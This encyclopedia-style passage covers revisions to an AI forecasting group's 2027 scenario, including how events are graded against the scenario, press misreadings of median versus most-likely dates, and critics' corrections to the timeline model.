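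The forecasters also grade events against the scenario. In April they thought reality was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measures. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. This comparison too covers only the years before the takeoff. The forecasters judged some predictions wrong, including one that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a priority.

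### How people read the revisions

Newspapers treated the move to later dates as a retreat. The group's January post lists errors in coverage by the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. Some articles implied that the group's forecasters had been confident of 2027, although the forecasters had stressed their uncertainty. Several compared the year the forecasters had once thought *most likely* with a new *median*, the year by which they gave the milestone a 50 per cent chance. Several also attributed to Kokotajlo a date on the group's website that was calculated from Lifland's estimates.

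Confusing the most likely year with the median made the forecast's delay look longer than it was. The scenario was set in 2027 because that was the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when it came out. By January 2026 his median was December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years from mid-2028, but about three and a half if counted from the scenario's year. The authors are partly to blame because they had not reported their medians prominently. In AXRP's *50*, an interview published in August 2026, Lifland said that they had tried to write what they thought most likely, and that one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode.

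Other critics examined the model itself, and one found mistakes in how the April 2025 version forecast dates. The authors paid him a $500 reward but maintained that an AI better than human programmers by 2027 was a serious possibility. Corrections to the model were one reason Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 that July.

All four headlines in the group's January post are about when disaster might come, not how long the takeoff would last. The forecasters wrote that the takeoff was "at least as important to forecast", although it got far less attention. Two months later they moved their dates for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier, but changed Kokotajlo's assumptions about takeoff only slightly.
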